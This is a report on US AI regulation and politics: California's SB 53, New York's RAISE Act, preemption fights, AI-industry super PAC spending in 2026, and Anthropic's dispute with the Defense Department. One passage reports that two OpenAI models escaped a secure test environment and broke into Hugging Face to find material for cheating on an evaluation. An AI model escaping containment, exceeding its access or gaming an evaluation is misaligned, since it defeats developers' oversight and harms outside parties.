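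Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote after the amendments that "substantial problems" remained. In a joint letter quoted in R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*, the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and other groups called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and asked for a veto. Among scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Meta's Yann LeCun opposed it.

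Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. Developers had made a similar argument in Brussels about uses and models. But Newsom rejected OpenAI's main point, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

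These reasons don't fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed a law that again singled out the largest models and imposed its main duties only on the richest developers. The main difference was that the new law required much less of them, so the cost to industry probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests. But he may not have got this concern from the companies' letters. In May, before Meta wrote to Wiener, he had told an AI symposium that over-regulation could put California "in a perilous position".

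### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law doesn't set a standard the framework must meet. For instance, a developer must explain how it uses outside evaluators, but could apparently comply by saying that it uses none.

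New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The bill was by assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the June version with California's law.

| | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations. The main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spend at least $100 million on computing power |
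| Dangerous models | No ban on release | Ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on safety | No protections |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |

New York's maximum penalties originally matched what SB 1047 would have imposed on a $100 million model. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for a lighter bill, and she signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and brought the act closer to California's. They kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

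California's legislature recorded its own concessions with unusual frankness. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators before the final votes, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had:

- dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
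- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer;
- narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- kept companies' assessments of models they use internally out of public view.

In this case, an official document attributes the changes to the bill's opponents but does not link particular changes to particular companies. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. A company can win a concession through an association without making the request in its own name. The opponents were also in a stronger position than in 2024 because Newsom had since shown that he was willing to use his veto.

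A $1 million fine is small for these companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned that much revenue about every eight minutes.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. SB 53 gave it several things that Wiener had refused in 2024, but left out the liability clause, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In his letter to Newsom, Amodei had warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 is a little stronger than that, since companies can be penalized for breaking their own promises, but not for promising too little. The law Anthropic endorsed therefore had much the same gap that Amodei had warned about, though Anthropic may reasonably have decided that a weak law was better than another veto.

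In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, instead proposed that California treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025) argued in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that federal bodies, unlike states, could run tests that required secret information. OpenAI would have satisfied California's law almost at once under this proposal, because it had just announced that it would sign the EU code and had already agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models.

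nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" and saw SB 53 as its target, although Lehane never named the bill. The critique is persuasive on one point. Lehane asked California to give credit for signing an agreement, when what matters is whether a company keeps it. The final law lets the state accept federal rules in place of its own reporting rules, but only if they are at least as strict, and it gives no credit for the EU code. If this clause was a response to OpenAI, it was a much narrower one than Lehane wanted.

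### The subpoenas

That same month, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin had moved to Encode, a small nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53. In October, he said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its lawsuit against Musk to intimidate critics. OpenAI also subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits, including the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had criticised the company's restructuring.

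Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to file a brief supporting Musk's side in the case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that had joined the campaign against its restructuring, and whether Musk was involved. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and said it had only commented on how the bill should fit with other standards.

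OpenAI was in court with Musk, a wealthy competitor, and could fairly ask whether he was funding its critics. That doesn't explain why it needed documents about SB 53, which had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. But answering such a demand costs a small nonprofit far more than sending it costs OpenAI, which may have made other groups more wary.

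### Preemption

Industry groups had fought these bills one state at a time. Preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject, would let them deal with every state at once. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, because the US Constitution ranks federal law above state law. A president generally cannot do so by order alone.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI rules in its submission on the administration's planned AI strategy. It proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state rules. Google also asked for preemption that month. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures in its March submission, and by August OpenAI (2025) was citing 1,000 and comparing them to rules that might have hindered the space race. Both figures are for proposed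 bills, most of which never become law, and include bills on many subjects other than frontier safety.

House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation to their budget bill in May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote it for the Senate, tying it to federal broadband money. Amodei opposed the moratorium in The New York Times and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties also opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it because she feared it would weaken state laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

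The size of that vote exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed. Supporters tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that had them. The order could not repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it could make such laws expensive to defend and perhaps discourage other states from passing them.

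David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, is the clearest link between the technology industry and this policy. Sacks, a venture capitalist, kept working at his firm while serving in government. The December order instructed the task force to consult him and assigned him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a federal law to preempt state ones. Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had opposed SB 1047.

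The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. His formal role is well documented, but there is no public evidence that a particular company wrote the policy for him. He also clashed with one of the frontier developers, Anthropic, which he accused in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and blamed for the wave of state legislation. His views were closest to those of investors in start-ups, whose companies had the least to gain from safety rules.

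On 20 March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for AI, which left the legislation to Congress. Wheeler and Baer complained in a Brookings article that it amounted to a series of "Congress should" statements, and called for an expert federal agency with power to enforce rules. Congress had not passed a comprehensive law by September.

### Fifty rulebooks or none

A developer sells the same model in every state, so a strict rule in California or New York affects users everywhere, including in states whose voters had no say in it. If fifty legislatures each define a dangerous model differently and set their own deadlines, companies will spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on safety. Growing start-ups would suffer most. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that states lack. These are good reasons to prefer one national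 law, and Wiener agreed. He told Bloomberg that regulation "should be handled at the federal level", but that Congress had a very poor record on technology and California should lead.

Wiener's side could point out that state laws contained the only binding American rules written specifically for catastrophic risks from frontier models, and that the 2025 moratorium would have suspended such laws for years without replacing them. Wiener recalled that technology companies had predicted an exodus from California when the state passed its privacy law in 2018. The companies stayed, and Congress still had not passed a general privacy law.

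The risk of states imposing conflicting rules on frontier AI safety has so far proved small. California and New York have different reporting deadlines, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. A real conflict would arise if one state required something that another prohibited. OpenAI stopped describing these laws as a patchwork, and in June 2026 it supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar measure in Illinois, SB 315, as common frameworks that "reduce fragmentation" (OpenAI, 2026). The argument about conflicting state rules is stronger for AI laws on subjects such as hiring or chatbots for children, where states' approaches vary more.

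OpenAI still wanted preemption, but now only of state laws on the same frontier risks, and only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. It also wanted Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. This was a substantial change from March 2025, when it offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws. Preemption on these terms could protect the public better than state laws do, if the federal law is at least as strong.

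### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026 OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company wanted the law to require developers to strengthen cybersecurity during development and to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models. A month earlier, two OpenAI models had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation.

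SB 53's reporting rules do not clearly cover such an incident. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category might have applied, which covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident in 2025 to satisfy the bill's opponents.

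Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers, though he thought the protections might still be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb such costs. The risk to start-ups depends mostly on whether California keeps the $500 million revenue threshold, because a rule that applies only to companies above it would affect OpenAI and its largest rivals. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays" to its research, so it had a commercial reason to want those rivals to bear the same costs.

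## AI company money in the 2026 US elections

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026, and rival groups from the AI industry spent more on his primary than on any other race that year. They spent the money through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Unlike lobbyists, who have to deal with whichever legislators the voters have chosen, donors to a super PAC can try to replace a legislator or make others afraid of being targeted next.

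### The two networks

Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in the company. Public First started a few months later to counter it, as Sledge recounts in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The figures below come mainly from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's spending tracker, and from Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026).

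| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Money raised | $80.8 million in public filings | More than $80 million by June 2026, by its own account. About $24 million of it reached its super PACs |
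| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Many accounts credit Leading the Future with $125 million, but that figure is the network's own claim. It had disclosed only $50 million as of April, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Brockman withdrew a promised $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and the network reported no new donations for the third quarter.

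The Brockmans gave their own money, so OpenAI itself is not among the network's leading donors. However, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found Leading the Future. Seven OpenAI employees took the other side, giving more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules, as Fearn reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026).

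Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress replaces them with something stronger. In public, the two groups can sound alike. After the Bores primary, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

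Both networks were also interested in state offices, which the totals for House and Senate races leave out. KERA News (2026) reported that Leading the Future funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported that a new group with links to the AI industry bought advertisements in Delaware's Democratic primary for attorney general. The state's attorney general had reviewed OpenAI's restructuring the year before.

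### What Anthropic's money may pay for

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network. Reuters wrongly reported that the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates", and Bloomberg Government made the same mistake in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The mistake was easy to make because Anthropic (2026) complained of the "vast resources" going to opposing political groups when it announced the gift, and did not mention any restriction on its use.

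Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated explicitly that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the group may not spend either of them on helping or hurting a candidate at any level of government. The company had stated a narrower version of this restriction in April, after Transformer asked whether the first gift broke the law against political contributions from government contractors. Legal caution may therefore explain the restriction as well as principle does.

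Even with this restriction, the gifts can affect elections. Tax rules allow a nonprofit like Public First Action to support candidates as long as this is not its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. For each dollar of Anthropic's money it spends on education, it can therefore spend almost a dollar from other donors on elections. Educational advertisements can also closely resemble campaigning. Public First Action ran advertisements that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards. Because the advertisements did not tell anyone how to vote, they do not necessarily count as political activity.

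Anthropic's policy requests deserve the same suspicion as OpenAI's. In February it wrote that the policies it was paying to promote did not serve its own interests, because they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. That is fair for transparency rules, but the policies also included export controls on AI chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. By July the company was asking for more than transparency, including a way for governments to slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. This goes well beyond SB 53 and is close to what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023.

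### Hidden donors and hidden suppliers

Super PACs have to name their donors, so anyone can look up who paid for Leading the Future's campaign against Bores. It is harder to find out who paid for his defence. Public First's super PACs list Public First Action as a major donor, and a nonprofit of that kind need not say where its own money came from. The public knows about Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic announced them. (Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit, Build American AI, but most of its election money came from donors it had to name.)

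Leading the Future is less open about whom it pays. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint against Think Big and American Mission with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, over $6.4 million, to a company called Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes both companies as Delaware corporations that were registered on the same day and give mail centres as their addresses.

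According to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, two such new companies could not conceivably have done all the work themselves and must have passed work to established firms. The law requires committees to disclose suppliers they pay through a shell company. The group suggests that those firms may not have wanted people to know they were working against AI regulation, or for both parties at once.

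By October the payments had grown to $21.3 million for Lantern and $17.4 million for Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis for The Intercept. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC had too few commissioners in office to act on complaints before the election.

### A threat that works without being carried out

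Leading the Future copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry and shares a strategist with Fairshake, that industry's main super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who favoured strict rules for cryptocurrency. After Brown lost, Fairshake announced that he would leave the Senate "thanks to our efforts". Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, called being anti-crypto "a good way to end your career".

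The method is to raise a very large fund, give some of it to friendly candidates in both parties, and spend heavily against a few opponents. It should mostly affect legislators who never face an attack. Suppose a member of Congress is considering sponsoring an AI safety bill. Few voters would reward her for it, since AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm. If she thinks there is even a small chance that the bill will bring $8 million of hostile advertising into her next primary, dropping it is the safe choice, so the fund can change her behaviour without spending anything against her.

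Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also changed their tone on Trump to suit their audience. Candidates who win with such help know who paid for it, but they have no mandate from voters on AI.

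Public First offers legislators the opposite incentive, since politicians who promote AI safety can hope the group will protect them. That promise also had an effect before anyone had funded it. Transformer points out that for two months, Public First looked like a serious rival to Leading the Future because people mistakenly believed Anthropic was funding super PACs.

In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, Campaign Legal Center (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the midterms, and argues that such spending drowns out ordinary voters. The total is useful for measuring how much a few rich people care about AI policy, but it is a poor measure of pressure in any one direction because it combines money from donors working against each other and includes Anthropic's money, which could not go to candidates.

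### The Bores primary

New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, votes so heavily for Democrats that its Democratic primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Jerry Nadler was retiring from the seat. Bores, a member of the state assembly, made AI regulation a central part of his campaign. Leading the Future, which had chosen him as its main target, spent about $8.2 million against him. Public First spent roughly $13 million supporting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

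On 23 June Bores lost with about 35 percent of the vote to 39 percent for Micah Lasher, another assembly member.

Published totals for the AI money in this primary run from $21 million to $27 million, mainly because they count different groups:

- Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two networks, about $13 million for Bores and $8 million against.
- The $27 million in Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, includes every super PAC that supported AI safety. Together they spent $19 million for Bores.

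The estimates of the money against Bores are nearly the same, but Rogelberg's headline is misleading in another way because neither company paid for the war. Brockman gave his own money, and Anthropic's gift could not be spent on elections.

NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election, but Bores's supporters outspent the network. Lasher also had $10 million of help from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul and Nadler, for whom he once worked. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was already expected to win. The spending against Bores and for Lasher came to about $18 million, close to what Bores's side spent, so money alone does not explain the outcome.

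The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Calvin campaigns for AI regulation, so he had good reason to describe the race this way. Friendly groups also spent $13 million to $19 million making Bores better known, which may explain part of his rise. Still, his opponents helped him get national attention for writing a state law, which is rare for an obscure candidate.

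Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million, but the winner still wanted to regulate the industry. Public First's side also got little for its money. By late June, groups supporting AI safety had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, and about two-thirds of it had gone to Bores.

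Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks were sending a message to other politicians. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and that Public First wanted to show that it would support them. White made the same point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), noting that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. On this view, Leading the Future could still point to a defeated opponent, whatever his successor believed.

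### November

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), White's first summary, reported that the two industries had spent $250 million and that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. White's longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses White's tracker to put AI spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. By comparison, Koltai reports that political advertising for the midterms passed $11 billion.

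The two industries also spent differently. Crypto groups put more than $64 million into the Ohio Senate race but failed to stop Brown from returning to the Senate. The AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely withdrew. Five days before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

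White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning towards one party. The table lists the competitive races called by 4 November in which AI groups had spent money. It excludes crypto spending. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group focused on AI.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R), including her primary | Annie Andrews (D) |
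| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
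| Kansas Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |

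By White's early count, AI groups spent only about $7 million backing the losing side in these races, compared with the $74.7 million she gives for AI and crypto together. Most of the losses she calls a "clobbering" were therefore crypto's.

Party explains the results in the table better than AI money does. Every Republican listed except Ricketts lost, whether opponents or supporters of AI regulation backed them. Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), and most of the losing Republicans would probably have lost without any AI group's involvement.

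AI may have mattered more as an issue than as a source of money. Chow says opposition to data centres helped shape several important races, and Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The nickname would have suited her campaign even without Leading the Future's involvement, but $5 million from the AI industry may have made it more believable.

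### What a win rate measures

Fairshake told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of the 93 races in which it spent money, about 92 percent. When White grouped the races by how competitive they were, Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the money had gone to losers. Each race counts equally in a win rate, whether a group made a small gift to a safe incumbent or ran a $64 million campaign, so any group can raise its rate by giving a little to candidates who would win anyway.

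The same caution applies to the AI networks, which also mostly supported incumbents and other favourites. A win in a safe seat does not show that the money affected voters. A grateful member of Congress may still answer the donor's calls, but a win rate cannot measure that influence.

Even in competitive races, wins and losses can be a misleading measure of influence on policy. Bores's defeat counts as a win for Leading the Future and a loss for Public First, but the winner wanted much of what Public First wants. Showing influence on policy would require knowing how the winners vote on AI bills and how they would have voted without the money. The first assessments appeared before the new Congress had met.

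### Did the threat silence legislators?

Several politicians challenged the AI industry and did well. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state senate and won. El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before he won in Michigan. Leading the Future itself spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of a federal bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Axios concluded after the June primaries that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic".

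These examples come from people who spoke up, so they cannot show how many others decided not to, or quietly abandoned a bill. Congress's failure to pass an AI safety law is also weak evidence of fear, because it failed to pass one in 2023 and 2024, before Leading the Future existed. A better test would compare legislators who faced a primary they might lose with similar ones who did not, and see whether the first group sponsored fewer AI bills after August 2025. Without such a comparison, the claim that AI money silenced Congress looks wrong, but it remains quite plausible that the money discouraged some members.

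Any fear of Leading the Future probably declined during 2026. Ron Conway, an investor, regretted giving it $500,000, according to an adviser cited by Hashim and Irwin. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Guardrails Alliance, which had an interest in the result, commissioned a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. If candidates believe such polls, they will fear attacks by Leading the Future less and want its support less.

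The network still finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores.

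## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense

In the earlier cases, companies tried to change what governments did, but in early 2026 the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tried to get Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a risk to national security. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

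### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By March 2026 Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report mentioned in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*.

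Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and fire without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department was running it.

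In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so better models could remove this objection. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI had made possible. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) also called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that does not depend on the model's reliability.

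### The deadline

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". On 24 February, he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.

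Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential. They are easier to reconcile than she allowed, since a tool can be both valuable and unreliable. But they do suggest that Hegseth mainly wanted the clause.

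Amodei refused on 26 February, writing in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

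Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a memo in which Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation does

Hegseth used two laws that let the department refuse to buy from a supplier and stop its contractors from using that supplier's products in certain work for the department. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 because it feared that suppliers could introduce counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. The second, section 4713 of the public contracts code, dates from 2018 and gives federal agencies a similar power.

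Neither law covers a contractor's other business. A company that makes both fighter jets and airliners would have to keep Claude out of the military systems, but its airliner division could still use it. Hegseth's announcement went much further. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and also sell services to the military, so the announcement, read literally, would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the announcement.

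CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row* reported that no American company had publicly received the designation before. The designation also damaged Anthropic's business well beyond the work it legally covered. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood.

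Contractors had reason to be cautious, because a software company may not know which parts of its product an engineer wrote with Claude. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on such cases. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely.

### Two courts

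Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
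| Interim ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, by 2 to 1 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech | The department acted over a contract term |
| Fair process | The government gave no notice or chance to respond beforehand | The department gave prompt notice and a fair chance to object |

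In April, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin found that the government kept changing its reasons. In March, Michael told her that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that Anthropic had no such access, the government argued that the company might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason. The department had also skipped safeguards. Its rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had done so while negotiating with the company. The record contained no discussion of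 milder measures. Lin did not order the department to keep using Claude and stressed that it could choose any supplier.

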